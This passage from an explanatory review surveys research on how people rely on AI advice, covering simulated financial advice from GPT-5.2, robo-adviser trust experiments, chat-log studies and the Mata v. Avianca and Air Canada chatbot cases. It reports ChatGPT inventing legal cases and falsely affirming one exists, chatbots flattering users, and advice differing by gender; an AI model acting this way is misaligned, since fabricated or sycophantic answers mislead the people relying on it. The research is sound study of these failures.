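In one example, a 25-year-old had written about wanting to go out more without sacrificing savings, and struggling to justify spending. The program assigned this message to a simulated 26-year-old with $62,223 of after-tax income and $24,380 saved. GPT-5.2 suggested keeping three to six months of essential spending in cash, investing 15% to 25% of pay, and moving $300 to $600 a month into an account called "FUN". The smaller model converted this advice into $44,378 of spending, $5,400 for safe assets and $12,445 for diversified share funds.

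On the broad questions, the advice was good by the standard of life-cycle theory. In every age group, more than a fifth of the real respondents had less than $10,000 in savings and investments, whereas nearly all the simulated people had more than that by age 30. A third of the real respondents owned no shares, but almost all the simulated people owned some. On average, the simulated people held about 65% of their wealth in shares, and this proportion fell after about age 45, as the theory recommends. Only about 1% of their money went into riskier holdings such as single companies' shares, cryptocurrency and gold.

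Part of this improvement arises because the simulated people followed the advice perfectly for decades, while the real respondents may have had family costs and lapses of discipline. When the researchers applied a single round of advice to respondents' actual finances, the changes were much smaller. Share ownership rose by 5 to 10 percentage points, and the average proportion of wealth in shares rose by about five percentage points.

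Choukhmane and colleagues note that they measured the effect of following the advice, not of receiving it. They cite early research on an AI-powered investment service whose customers did act on its recommendations. Customers who intervened more got worse returns for the risk they took, although this may reflect the kind of customer who intervenes.

The simulation also left out debt, housing and insurance, and the simulated people could not borrow, so good advice on share funds doesn't show that a chatbot can help someone decide which loan to pay off first. The omission is serious because people with debts are among the most likely to ask a chatbot for financial advice. Michigan Public's *AI chatbots are offering financial advice. Should you trust them?* reports that the largest group of AI users in a J.D. Power survey were "overextended", meaning that they might be slightly over budget and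 have some debt.

### Where the advice goes wrong

The advice was weaker on matters that need more careful judgement. In life-cycle theory, a person chooses how much to spend in each year (*c*₀, *c*₁, *c*₂ and so on) to make this total as large as possible:

*u*(*c*₀) + β*u*(*c*₁) + β²*u*(*c*₂) + …

Here *u*(*c*) is the satisfaction a person gets from spending *c* in a year, and β is the weight they give next year compared with this one. The full model also allows for uncertainty and the chance of dying. Each extra dollar spent in a year adds less satisfaction than the one before, so people gain by moving money from good years to bad ones.

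Someone who loses their job should draw on savings to avoid a sharp fall in living standards. In the simulation, losing a job cut income by about half, and following GPT-5.2's advice cut spending by a similar proportion, even when people had plenty of accessible savings. In the life-cycle model, spending barely fell. GPT-5.2 mentioned emergency funds or other ready cash in 84% of its answers, so its advice led people to build up a reserve and then hardly use it. Some caution is reasonable, since real people don't know their chances of finding work as precisely as the model specifies them, but emergency funds are meant to cover events such as job loss.

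GPT-5.2 also relied on rules of thumb. Of the saving rates it recommended, 31% were multiples of 10%. This probably does little harm, because saving 20% of income instead of 19% makes little difference and a round number is easier to remember. Its advice to retired people matters more: over 98% of the withdrawals it recommended were 4% of a person's assets or less, in line with a rule that many human advisers use. People in the life-cycle model almost never withdrew so little. Few respondents mentioned wanting to leave money to their children, which might have been a reason to withdraw less.

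GPT-5.2 advised people to save so much that its advice fits the theory only if β is about 1.034, which would mean caring slightly more about next year than about this one. Choukhmane and colleagues consider that unrealistic and suggest a more charitable reading, in which GPT-5.2 sets a high target because people tend to fall short of their targets. If so, people who follow the advice exactly would save too much.

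The advice also did little to control risk as markets moved. Suppose a woman has $60,000 in shares and $40,000 in bonds, and wants to keep 60% of her money in shares. If the shares rise by half, they are worth $90,000, or 69% of the total. To get back to 60%, she would have to sell $12,000 of shares and buy bonds. GPT-5.2 tended to direct new savings and leave existing investments alone, so the proportion in shares drifted almost exactly as the market moved it. Real investors also let the proportion drift, but only about half as much.

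A more detailed prompt fixed some of these problems. The researchers gave GPT-5.2 the person's full finances and assumptions about returns and taxes, and told it to act as a professional adviser trained in life-cycle planning. Spending then fell less after a job loss, and GPT-5.2 relied less on round numbers and the 4% rule, but it still did not rebalance. Adding the financial details to people's own messages, without the planning instructions, barely changed the cut in spending after a job loss. People would therefore need to know how to ask for this kind of planning, and those who knew how would need less advice.

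These faults are not specific to one model. Choukhmane and colleagues found similar patterns with Google's Gemini 3 Flash and the newer GPT-5.6 Terra.

### Different advice for men and women

People in the simulation had about 4% less wealth at age 60 when it used only messages written by women than when it used only messages written by men. The advice in response to women's messages put about three percentage points less of their money into shares. Men wrote more about shares and investment strategies, and women wrote more about debt and safe accounts.

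To test whether GPT-5.2 also treated men and women differently, the researchers added either "I am a man" or "I am a woman", chosen at random, to the 83% of messages that did not reveal the writer's gender. In a single year, GPT-5.2 recommended a share in diversified funds that was 1.50 percentage points lower for messages written by women and labelled as women's than for messages written by men and labelled as men's. Differences in what men and women wrote accounted for 0.96 points, about two-thirds of the gap, and the label accounted for the other 0.54 points.

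This split comes from advice for one year at a time, so it doesn't show how much each part contributes to the gap in wealth at 60. It also measures the effect of stating one's gender outright. The effect might be different if a user mentions a husband in passing or if the model has details saved from earlier conversations.

If a woman says that she wants to keep her money safe, recommending fewer shares may be good advice, but it is harder to justify recommending fewer to her than to a man who wrote the same words. GPT-5.2 may have treated gender as a clue to how much risk a person wants, or repeated a stereotype from its training data. Labels stating that the writer was Black, Asian or White made almost no difference to the recommended investments.

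A woman using the chatbot could not detect the effect of the label from her own conversations because the chatbot's advice varies too much at random. When the researchers sent the same messages five times, the recommended proportion in shares had a median standard deviation of 6.5 percentage points, about 12 times the effect of the label. Over many years of advice, a consistent difference still adds up, while random variation tends to cancel out.

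The advice was somewhat less helpful for people who may have needed it most. Messages from people who had not recently used AI for financial advice led to about 6% less wealth at 60 than messages from people who had, mainly because GPT-5.2 advised them to save less. Messages from people who got at least one of five financial literacy questions wrong led to about 4% less wealth than messages from people who got all five right.

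### Whether investors can tell good advice from bad

An expert can sometimes catch poor AI advice by supplying more facts. Michigan Public describes how Danielle Harrison, a financial planner, told an AI that her husband was joining her firm and asked how to structure the business. It confidently recommended an S corporation, a type of company with some tax advantages. After she gave it more information, it recommended a limited liability company instead. Harrison kept asking because she knew the subject, but most people would have had no reason to doubt the first answer.

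*Are Generative AI Agents Effective Personalized Financial Advisors?* (Takayanagi, Izumi and colleagues, 2025) tested whether ordinary investors could judge an AI adviser. The researchers recruited 64 people at a university who were interested in investment and analysed data from 60 of them. Each participant played an investor described in a short written profile. One investor wanted fast-growing healthcare companies, another steady dividends, and a third was willing to take risks on undervalued companies.

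The adviser, a small language model (Llama 3.1 8B), first interviewed the participant about the investor's preferences. The participant then discussed shares in four companies with it, one company at a time, and ranked the companies by how much they would want to invest in each. A financial expert had already scored how well each company matched the investor's profile, so a ranking could be judged without waiting to see whether the shares made money.

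The researchers compared the two rankings using Spearman's correlation, which is 1 when they are identical, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. If someone ranks four shares correctly except for swapping the top two, the correlation is 0.8.

Half the participants compared a general adviser with one that used information it had collected in the interview. The other half compared two personalised advisers, one designed to be extroverted and agreeable and the other to be conscientious and more reserved.

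| Adviser | Match with expert, all sessions | Preferences mostly captured | Preferences mostly missed | Willingness to use it (out of 7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | 0.11 | not applicable | not applicable | 5.3 |
| Personalised | 0.31 | 0.48 | −0.23 | 5.5 |
| Personalised, extroverted | 0.12 | 0.24 | −0.29 | 5.5 |
| Personalised, conscientious | 0.26 | 0.37 | −0.03 | 4.9 |

Personalised advice helped when the adviser had understood the investor. When it had not, participants' rankings tended to correlate slightly negatively with the expert's. The published averages imply that the standard personalised adviser failed to understand the investor in only about seven sessions, so the size of the harm is very uncertain. Still, advice tailored to a mistaken view of the investor could plausibly be worse than general advice.

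Across all profiles, the AI advisers captured 70% of the investors' preferences, compared with 85% for a human expert. For the risk-taking investor, they captured 53%, close to what guessing would achieve, while the expert captured 89%. Some participants confused terms such as "growth" and "value" shares, and some contradicted themselves. The model sometimes made up preferences that the participant had not expressed.

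Participants hardly noticed whether the advice was personalised. They rated the general and personalised advisers almost equally for understanding their needs (5.8 and 5.7 out of 7) and equally for competence. Across the seven qualities they rated, the only statistically significant difference was in providing financial knowledge, where the personalised adviser scored higher.

The adviser's personality had more effect. Participants were significantly more willing to use the extroverted adviser again, even though their rankings matched the expert's less closely after talking to it. An analysis of the wording suggests this was because the extroverted adviser used more positive language and tended to pass over serious drawbacks, while the conscientious one expressed more doubt. People may want to use an adviser again partly because they enjoy hearing good news about an investment.

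Takayanagi and colleagues also write that people were more satisfied with the extroverted adviser and trusted it more emotionally, but the evidence for this is mixed. The satisfaction scores were 5.6 and 5.3, a gap that could easily be chance. The gap in emotional trust was significant only among participants whose preferences both advisers had mostly captured (5.2 against 4.7). The paper doesn't report a significance test for the gap in ranking quality between the two personalities. The finding that people preferred the worse adviser is a reasonable warning, but it comes from about 30 people ranking four shares each and needs a larger trial with a newer model. The participants were acting for imaginary investors, and might have noticed more if their own savings had been at stake.

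### When a banker has the final say

One proposed safeguard is to have a qualified person review the AI's advice before the customer sees it. In *My Advisor, Her AI and Me*, Yang, Bauer and colleagues (2025) tested how this review affects customers in a field experiment with one of Germany's largest savings banks. The AI was a model trained on more than a million past personal loans to predict whether a borrower would fail to repay, and it was right 73% of the time.

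In September 2021, 27 of the bank's advisers assessed a set of past loans, saw the AI's estimate of the risk and made a final recommendation. Their recommendations differed from the AI's 30% of the time, but these differences neither improved nor significantly reduced accuracy. The AI alone and the advisers' most common final recommendation were each correct for seven of the ten loans that the researchers then showed to customers.

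The researchers recruited customers visiting two branches and analysed the decisions of 130. For each loan, each customer got €100 and decided whether to invest it, first alone and then after seeing advice. At least one in ten customers would receive the real proceeds of one of their decisions. The researchers told some customers that the advice came from an AI and others that it came from a banker working with an AI. A third group saw the banker-and-AI advice but was told only about the banker.

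On the four loans where both sources gave identical advice, customers' final decisions matched that advice 79.2% of the time when they thought a banker was involved and 68.3% of the time when they thought it came from an AI alone. Across all ten loans, the banker's involvement raised agreement by 15.5 percentage points, after adjusting for differences in the advice and the customers.

The advice on those four loans was the same, so its quality cannot explain the gap. Customers who heard only about the banker followed the advice at least as often as those who heard about both the banker and the AI. This counts against the explanation that customers expected a banker and an AI working together to be more accurate. Yang and colleagues then ran an online experiment in which they told all participants that the advice was right about 70% of the time, whatever its source. Before hearing this, participants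 had expected bankers to be right less often than that. After adjustment, they still followed the banker-and-AI advice about seven percentage points more often than the AI's.

Yang and colleagues conclude that the banker's presence made people feel more comfortable relying on the advice, especially when they were unsure of their own decisions. They call this feeling emotional trust. Their data only partly support this explanation. When they accounted for emotional trust, the banker's estimated effect fell only from 7.1 to 5.9 points, so most of it remains unexplained. They also measured emotional trust only after people had decided, so the direction of cause is uncertain, as it was for Shaw and Nave.

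Customers who thought a banker was involved also earned more, because most of the advice was right. The main results combine right and wrong recommendations, so they don't show whether the banker made people more likely to follow the wrong ones. Yang and colleagues warn that a banker could have this effect if the advice were poor. A banker who approves an AI's recommendations without improving them would make customers more confident in the same mistakes. Rules requiring a person to oversee AI could then increase over-reliance, unless that person catches enough errors to make up for it.

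### A proof that people ignored

The bankers reassured customers without making the advice more accurate. In *Formal verification for roboadvisors*, Tausch, Wischnewski and colleagues (2025) tested the opposite case, a strong guarantee of quality that gives little personal reassurance. They asked 520 people in an online experiment to imagine that they had inherited €100,000 and could let an online bank's robo-adviser invest any part of it.

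One group of participants read about a robo-adviser called FinBot with no information about its quality. A second group read that TÜV, a German inspection body best known for testing cars, had certified it, and a third read that computer scientists had formally verified it. A fourth group had a certified human adviser called Holger Müller.

Formal verification proves mathematically that a program will behave as specified for every possible input, whereas ordinary testing covers only some inputs. It could prove, for example, that a robo-adviser never recommends a high-risk portfolio to someone who has asked for low risk, but not that the portfolios it does recommend will make money.

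The proof did not increase trust. On a five-point scale, participants rated their trust in the verified FinBot at 3.04, the certified one at 3.06 and the one without any guarantee at 3.16, differences small enough to be due to chance. Participants felt they understood the verified version better than the one with no guarantee.

The results don't show that verification was "decisive for investment behavior", the possibility raised in the paper's title. The median investment was €65,000 with the verified FinBot and €50,000 with each of the other two. The averages were much closer, at about €56,000, €54,500 and €51,700, and differences that large would arise by chance more than half the time if verification and certification had no effect. The money was imaginary, and the researchers did not explain verification in much detail, so many participants may not have realised how strong a guarantee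 it was.

People reacted far more strongly to results. Participants read that, after five years, the investment had either gained 10% a year or lost 3% a year, and that market conditions were partly responsible. Those who read about a gain rated the adviser's dependability at 4.9 on a seven-point scale, compared with 3.4 for those who read about a loss. Participants largely ignored a guarantee about how the adviser worked and judged the adviser by an outcome that depended heavily on luck.

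### Changing beliefs and admitting mistakes

Good advice may do little for someone if the adviser doesn't challenge their mistaken belief. Eric So, a financial economist at MIT, studied this with Andrew Lo and Jillian Ross by building a chatbot to correct financial misconceptions. According to Zaino, in *AI Financial Advisors and the Surprising Ways We Put Trust in AI*, people who used it moved away from their mistaken beliefs, and the change lasted. An ordinary chatbot had about the same effect as asking people to pause and think again, or giving them a box to explain their belief.

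In So's view, ordinary chatbots' tendency to agree with their users is partly to blame. His result is compatible with Choukhmane and colleagues' finding that chatbots' advice was mostly sound, because a chatbot can recommend a diversified fund to someone who asks an open question and still not correct someone who is sure a favourite company can't fail.

The purpose-built chatbot worked because its designers had instructed it to push back, but a chatbot that pushed back with a false claim might also be persuasive. In the experiments of Jones and colleagues, an AI adviser changed many people's minds when it argued for wrong answers. Designers of such a tool would need to limit it to correcting well-established errors. For example, economists broadly agree that one company's shares are riskier than a diversified fund, but they disagree about how much of a pension should be in shares. Correcting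 people's beliefs also doesn't always change their behaviour.

People may also hide mistakes that an adviser needs to know about. In other research, with Abigail Sussman and Fiona Yang of the University of Chicago, So found that people rated human advisers as more competent than AI, but that embarrassment affected what they were willing to reveal. Zaino reports that people would readily give a financial adviser information if a medical emergency had caused their problem, but were less willing if the cause was frivolous spending. They were more open with an AI, which they did not expect to judge them.

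This could give a chatbot an advantage over a more skilled human adviser. Suppose a man owes £8,000 on credit cards because of online gambling. If he tells the adviser only that he has debts, he may get a sensible repayment plan that fails the next time he gambles. If he tells a chatbot about the gambling, it could suggest blocking payments to betting sites. But his frankness would help only if the chatbot used the information well, and he might mistake the relief of not being judged for a sign that the advice was good.

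### Duties and redress

Customers who cannot judge financial advice depend on the law to make advisers careful and to compensate customers when advisers are not. In the United States, the Investment Advisers Act of 1940 makes investment advisers fiduciaries, so they must act in their clients' best interests and disclose conflicts of interest. Robo-advisers that register under the Act owe the same duty. Brokers who recommend investments to ordinary customers must follow a separate rule, Regulation Best Interest, which took effect in 2020. A customer with a complaint against a broker can usually take it to arbitration run by FINRA, the brokerage industry's self-regulatory body.

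In the UK, a firm that recommends a particular investment to a customer normally needs authorisation from the Financial Conduct Authority. It must find out about the customer's finances, aims and experience, and recommend only investments that suit them. If the firm rejects a complaint, the customer can take it to the Financial Ombudsman Service for free, and the ombudsman's decision binds the firm if the customer accepts it. If the firm has gone out of business, the Financial Services Compensation Scheme may pay compensation up to a limit.

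General chatbots normally operate outside these arrangements. A user can get the same questions from a chatbot as from an authorised adviser, but the chatbot's developer does not usually register as an adviser or take on a duty to check that a recommendation suits the user. Someone in the UK who loses money by following a chatbot's advice generally can't go to the ombudsman or the compensation scheme, and would have to rely on ordinary consumer or negligence law. A bank that uses AI to prepare its own advice, however, remains responsible for it.

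These duties don't guarantee good advice. Choukhmane and colleagues cite research showing that human advisers can be expensive, give poor advice and have conflicts of interest. The rules also don't protect people from bad luck, because a complaint about unsuitable advice depends on what the adviser knew or should have found out at the time, not on whether the investment later lost value. Fok and Weld similarly argue that reliance should be judged by the strategy, not the result.

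The rules matter most when an adviser misunderstands an investor and the investor doesn't notice, as Takayanagi and colleagues observed. If an authorised firm recorded a cautious client as a risk-taker and sold her unsuitable shares, it could have to compensate her. If a general chatbot made the same mistake, she would probably have to bear the loss herself.

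## Records of real conversations and reported failures

People in an experiment know that someone is studying them, and the researchers usually choose the questions. Records of ordinary conversations avoid both problems, but they rarely show whether an answer was right or what the person did with it. Court judgments and databases of AI failures describe harm in more detail, but only for cases that became known.

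### What people type after an answer

In *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, Biswas and Lin (2026) studied 489,283 pairs, each consisting of a chatbot's answer and the user's next message. The pairs come from about 98,000 English-language conversations in two public collections. ShareChat contains conversations with ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and Perplexity that people had shared publicly. WildChat contains ChatGPT conversations that users had agreed to donate.

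In about three-quarters of the pairs, the chatbot had made a claim or recommendation that someone could check, and the user's reply engaged with it. A language model sorted these 368,644 replies into three groups:

- Checking: the user asks for evidence or confirmation without offering another answer, as in "Are you sure?"
- Challenging: the user says the answer is wrong or proposes a correction.
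- Accepting: the user carries on without visibly doing either.

Users checked or challenged the answer in 28.7% of these replies and accepted it in the other 71.3%. Nobody assessed whether the answers were correct, so the 71.3% is not a rate of over-reliance. Most of the accepted answers may have been correct, and some of the challenges may have been mistaken.

Users who don't comment on an answer are also counted as accepting it. Someone who confirms a tax rate on a government website before asking the next question gets the same label as someone who believed the chatbot at once. Because each pair needs a reply from the user, the data leave out users who gave up on the chatbot and left. They also leave out the last answer in each conversation, which may well be the one the person acted on.

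The labels are uncertain too. One person audited 200 examples of each label and agreed with 89% of the "checking" labels, 92% of the "challenging" labels and 81% of the "accepting" labels. If all the rejected "accepting" replies were checks or challenges, users would have questioned about 40% of answers. But some of those replies may not have belonged in the sample, and no second person has tested whether the categories are clear enough to apply consistently.

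How often users questioned answers varied widely between conversations. In the most sceptical tenth of conversations with at least five relevant replies, users questioned at least 71% of answers. Conversations that opened with a request for technical help were more likely to fall in that tenth (14%) than those that opened with a writing task (5%). One plausible reason is that people soon find out when code doesn't run.

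Users challenged an answer 34.6% of the time when they had challenged the previous one, and 10.1% of the time when they had accepted it. Most of this difference arises because some conversations contain more disputes throughout, since about three-quarters of it remained when Biswas and Lin shuffled the order of replies within each conversation. The rest, about six percentage points, could mean that catching a mistake makes people warier, or that the chatbot had failed to fix the original mistake.

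### Authority without a link

Chatbots often claimed outside support without giving a web address where readers could check it. In the same 368,644 pairs, 31.9% of answers invoked research, experts, reports or some other authority, while 1.33% contained a written-out web address.

A program found the appeals to authority by matching phrases, and when a person reviewed about 20 of its matches, only 67% were genuine. Correcting for this would lower the share to about 21%, still 16 times the share with a web address. The figure for addresses probably understates how often users saw links, because the released records can omit links that appeared on screen. For example, only 0.5% of Perplexity's recorded answers contain a written-out address, although Perplexity is known for showing its sources.

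Users questioned some kinds of answer more than others. After controlling for the topic, the chatbot model and the length of the answer, Biswas and Lin found that the ratio of checks to acceptances was 10% higher when the answer expressed uncertainty and 83% higher when the chatbot refused part of the request. With coarser controls, the ratio was also 73% higher when the answer contained a web address. Chatbots may cite sources more often on disputed subjects, which users would question anyway, so the links may not cause the extra checking. Only experiments that add links or hedges at random can separate their effects from those of the subject.

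The features of an answer poorly predicted whether the user would question it, scoring 0.55 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect prediction. The opening topic, the type of request and the position in the conversation were slightly better predictors, at 0.59.

### Students and ChatGPT during a quiz

Zheng and colleagues came closer to measuring over-reliance, because their records of 315 quiz conversations include the quality of ChatGPT's reply and the student's final answer. In autumn 2023, 182 students at an American university used ChatGPT (GPT-4) for half an hour instead of the classmates they normally worked with.

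Their scheme labels each conversation by whether the reply was correct, whether it was relevant, whether the student followed it, and whether the student's final answer was right. A wrong reply automatically counts as irrelevant, which leaves 12 possible combinations of these four yes-or-no labels. "Failed application", for example, means the student followed a correct and relevant reply but still got the question wrong. The published counts give the following results.

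| ChatGPT's reply | Conversations | Student followed it | Right in the end, if followed | Right in the end, if not followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct and relevant | 212 | 131 (62%) | 65 of 131 (50%) | 35 of 81 (43%) |
| Correct but beside the point | 47 | 2 (4%) | 1 of 2 | 6 of 45 (13%) |
| Wrong | 56 | 30 (54%) | 17 of 30 (57%) | 9 of 26 (35%) |

Zheng and colleagues conclude that students did not over-rely on ChatGPT, pointing out that 46 conversations ended with a student ignoring good advice and failing, while 13 ended with a student following wrong advice and failing. But students had 212 chances to make the first mistake and only 56 to make the second, so they made the two at about the same rate (22% and 23%).

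Students also followed wrong replies almost as often as correct and relevant ones, and the difference of eight percentage points could easily be due to chance. They hardly ever followed irrelevant replies. They seem to have been better at noticing that a reply did not answer their question than that it was false, though some irrelevant replies, such as an apology for being unable to draw a graph, gave them nothing to follow.

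Oddly, the table shows that students who followed a wrong reply ended up with the right answer slightly more often than those who followed a correct one. The labels may explain this. A language model, GPT-4o, assigned the first three, and it was told to mark ChatGPT wrong if it made an error anywhere in the conversation, even if the student used a different part. "Following" was also hard to define. In the paper's example of failed application, ChatGPT gave the correct formula for entropy, but the student divided by 20 instead of 293, apparently using Celsius instead of kelvin. The caption says that the student did not follow the advice, although the category covers only students who did. GPT-4o agreed with human experts more than 85% of the time, but the experts had labelled only 30 conversations, and some of those were given to GPT-4o as examples.

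The researchers then tried to predict which students would follow ChatGPT. Their best models were right 78% of the time, compared with about 52% for always guessing that the student followed it. In the model they examined most closely, the strongest predictor was how closely the student's messages resembled the quiz question. Long and complex conversations also predicted following, while the subject and type of question made almost no difference.

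The first predictor works because a student who types in the quiz question gets an answer she can follow, whereas one who asks what entropy means still has to solve the problem. These models predict whether students followed ChatGPT's answers, right or wrong, so they can't identify students who over-rely on it.

### Behaviour that goes with over-reliance

A chat log omits most of what a person does between messages. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) recorded this activity in a laboratory-style experiment, reported in *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, using a browser extension that logged each click, scroll, keystroke, copy and paste. The 77 participants ranked items for surviving on the moon or in a desert, summarised a scientific article and planned a trip to Copenhagen, with 15 minutes for each task.

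The researchers had told the chatbot to include plausible errors and to defend them. It might recommend an attraction that was not in Copenhagen, or argue that matches were vital on the moon. For the article and trip tasks, they measured over-reliance as the share of these errors that remained in a participant's finished work. For the survival task, they measured how much worse a participant's ranking was with the chatbot than without it.

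The researchers cut each recording into stretches of 10 to 60 seconds, used software to group similar sequences of actions, and compared the groups with the over-reliance scores. They found five signs of over-reliance.

| Task | More over-reliant users | Less over-reliant users |
|---|---|---|
| Trip | Pasted five or six times a minute, often whole paragraphs, without editing | Pasted one to three times a minute and sometimes edited the text |
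| Article and trip | No matching pattern | Read the task carefully before starting |
| Survival | Went back to the chatbot's answer for each item | Read the chatbot's answer, then ranked the items themselves |
| Article | Scrolled quickly and pasted long blocks | Changed particular words and sentences |
| Survival | Paused, questioned the chatbot, then accepted its answer | No matching pattern |

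The link between pasting and over-reliance is partly true by definition, because the more of the chatbot's text a participant pasted unedited, the more of its errors ended up in the finished work. Reading the task first is a more informative sign, because it happened before the participant had accepted any of the chatbot's output. Some of the less over-reliant participants said they had formed a rough idea of their own answer before turning to the chatbot.

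The last sign is the most surprising because the participants who showed it had noticed that something might be wrong. They asked reasonable questions, such as "But there is no air on the moon?", and one reported discussing a disagreement with the chatbot until "it convinced me". Liu and colleagues suggest that these participants had doubts but did not look for evidence elsewhere. However, only nine people showed this pattern, and the chatbot was instructed to stand by its errors.

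None of the five signs is ready to be used as a warning of over-reliance. Of the 54 recurring patterns that passed the researchers' tests, 36 had no clear link with over-reliance, and Liu and colleagues say they have too little data to build a predictive model. A participant who is short of time might also paste quickly without trusting the chatbot much.

### Where logs and experiments agree

Chat logs and experiments both indicate that asking a chatbot to confirm its own answer is weak protection against mistakes. Biswas and Lin count "Are you sure?" as scrutiny, even though the user is asking the same source that made the claim. In Liu's experiment, people who asked such questions often ended up accepting the error, and Jones and colleagues found that conversation made an adviser more persuasive whether or not the adviser was right. A high rate of checking in chat logs would therefore not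 show that users were catching mistakes.

The studies differ on how often people follow wrong answers. Zheng's quiz students followed 54% of ChatGPT's wrong replies, compared with 86% for the programming students studied by Pitts and colleagues and about 80% for Shaw and Nave's first group of participants. Zheng's students also did not follow 38% of the correct and relevant replies, while the programming students rejected only 2.4% of the right recommendations.

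Much of this gap probably comes from the kind of help people got. The programming chatbot recommended a complete answer to every problem. Most of the quiz students asked about a concept or a procedure, and the reply often left them with work to do. The quiz students were also new to ChatGPT, and nearly half used it for only one question. The laboratory figures are probably a better guide to cases where an assistant offers a finished answer, and the quiz figures to cases where someone uses it for help along the way.

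### The lawyer and the invented cases

Two court cases show how an error unfolded, from the question to the consequences. In the first, Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca, saying that a metal serving cart had hurt his knee during a flight. Avianca asked the court to dismiss the claim because it was filed too late. Judge Castel's June 2023 sanctions order in *Mata v. Avianca* describes what Mata's lawyers did next.

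Steven Schwartz, who did the research, normally worked in New York's state courts, and his firm's legal database gave him little access to federal cases. He turned to ChatGPT, which he had never used before and assumed was "like a super search engine". His first message told ChatGPT to argue that an airline's bankruptcy paused the time limit, rather than asking whether it could. When he asked for supporting cases, ChatGPT invented them, with judges' names and quotations.

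Schwartz looked up one of the invented cases, *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, and could not find it. He still relied on the AI and cited the case, supposing it might be unpublished or hard to get. His colleague Peter LoDuca signed the court filing without reading any of the cases because he trusted Schwartz, with whom he had worked for more than 25 years.

Avianca's lawyers reported in March 2023 that they could not find most of the cases. In April the judge, P. Kevin Castel, ordered LoDuca to produce them, and he and Schwartz submitted excerpts that ChatGPT had written. At some point Schwartz asked ChatGPT whether *Varghese* was real, and it replied that the case "does indeed exist". He first presented this exchange as evidence that ChatGPT had misled him, and later said the exchange had confirmed his suspicions.

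Castel held the two lawyers and their firm jointly liable for a $5,000 fine. He also ordered them to write to each judge whom ChatGPT had falsely named as the author of an opinion. ABA Journal's *Lawyers who 'doubled down' and defended ChatGPT's fake cases must pay $5K* reports six such opinions. The fine does not reflect all the harm, which includes the time that Avianca's lawyers and the court spent looking for cases that did not exist.

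Castel imposed the penalty because he found that both men had acted in bad faith, not because of over-reliance alone. He wrote that using a reliable AI tool is not inherently improper, but that lawyers must make sure their filings are accurate. He also said that the record would have looked quite different if they had admitted the problem soon after Avianca raised it.

### The airline's chatbot

In the second case, the customer had much less reason to doubt the answer. In November 2022, Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, and Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book flights between Vancouver and Toronto. According to the site's chatbot, customers who had already travelled could claim the reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but the page it linked to ruled out claims after travel.

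Moffatt booked at full price and applied for the refund within a week. Air Canada later admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" but refused to pay. It argued that the correct rule was on its website and that it was not liable for what the chatbot said.

A small-claims tribunal in British Columbia rejected Air Canada's argument about liability. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, Rivers (2024) called the argument "a remarkable submission", because a chatbot is just part of a company's website. He held the airline responsible for negligent misrepresentation and ordered it to pay C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 with interest and fees. He also found that Moffatt had relied on the chatbot reasonably, since customers have no reason to know that one part of a website is accurate and another is not.

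Schwartz and Moffatt both over-relied by the usual definition, because both accepted something false. Their cases differ under Fok and Weld's definition, which is based on the strategy instead of the result. Moffatt asked a company about its own refund rules, through a tool the company had provided for such questions. Schwartz kept relying on the AI's answers after his own search had failed, in work he had a professional duty to check.

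Neither ruling settles who pays when an ordinary person loses money by following advice from a general chatbot. Castel disciplined lawyers, and Rivers held a company responsible for information its own website gave a customer. Air Canada told the tribunal nothing about how its chatbot worked, and Moffatt used it weeks before ChatGPT's release, so it may not have run on a large language model.

### What incident counts can show

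Ibrahim and colleagues estimated how common over-reliance is in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports of harm or near harm involving AI. They used three language models to classify 1,339 incidents, based on their titles and descriptions, by whether people had trusted an AI system without adequate checking or supervision. In 147 incidents (11%), all three models found over-reliance. The incidents cover every kind of AI, not only chatbots.

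The true number could be much higher. One of the researchers labelled 100 incidents by hand without seeing the models' labels. The published results imply that the models flagged 37 of these incidents, that the researcher agreed on 26 of the 37, and that the researcher found 11 more cases among the 63 the models had not flagged. If the same error rates held throughout the database, about 310 incidents, or 23%, would involve over-reliance. This estimate is rough because it depends on one person's judgement and the paper's description of how it drew the sample does not match its table.

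Even with a perfect count, the database could not show how often people over-rely on AI, because it doesn't record how many times people received wrong answers or even how many times they used AI. Reports of over-reliance could double in a year while the risk per use halved, if people used AI four times as much and the same share of failures reached the database. Reports could also double because journalists became more interested in AI mistakes, even if the risk stayed the same. The 11% is a share of reported failures, so it could rise because other kinds of failure became rarer.

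The totals also depend on what each database counts. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) compares the AI Incident Database with one run by the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries. The AI Incident Database includes alleged harms and near misses. The OECD database counts events that led to harm as incidents and lists events that could plausibly have done so as "hazards". According to the paper, people report so few AI harms that even a database that overcounts some incidents probably gives a reasonable lower limit for most kinds of harm.

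Mistakes in ordinary uses of chatbots are probably the most under-reported. Opposing lawyers found the invented cases Schwartz cited because they had a professional reason to look up every citation. Moffatt discovered the chatbot's mistake because Air Canada refused the refund. A student who learns a false rule, or a saver who picks a poor pension on a chatbot's advice, may never discover the mistake and so never report it.

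## Designs that raise, lower or correct reliance

People who never discover a mistake have no reason to become more careful, so many researchers have turned to the design of the assistant. Its maker decides how it talks, whether it shows sources and when it declines to answer. Some of these choices make people trust the answers more without making the answers more accurate. Others are meant to make people more careful, but a design that makes people distrust every answer also reduces over-reliance. A good remedy has to lead people to accept fewer wrong answers without rejecting more right ones.

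### Flattery and warmth

Sycophancy is an AI's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy. Cheng and colleagues (2026, *Science*) found that 11 language models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than ordinary people did. If people endorsed 40 actions out of 100, the models would endorse about 60. Users also trusted the flattering versions more.

Researchers often can't mark answers to questions about how someone behaved as right or wrong, so the 49% is not an error rate. But an adviser's endorsement is weak evidence that someone behaved well if the adviser endorses most things, and people who want a second opinion seem to trust such an adviser more.

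Sycophancy can also lead to factual errors. In *Disclosures & Disclaimers*, Bo, Kumar and colleagues gave students on a university database course a GPT-4 tutor. On one question that had "None of these" as an option, students asked the tutor things like whether option C was correct. The researchers attribute its unhelpful and sometimes misleading replies to its tendency to agree.

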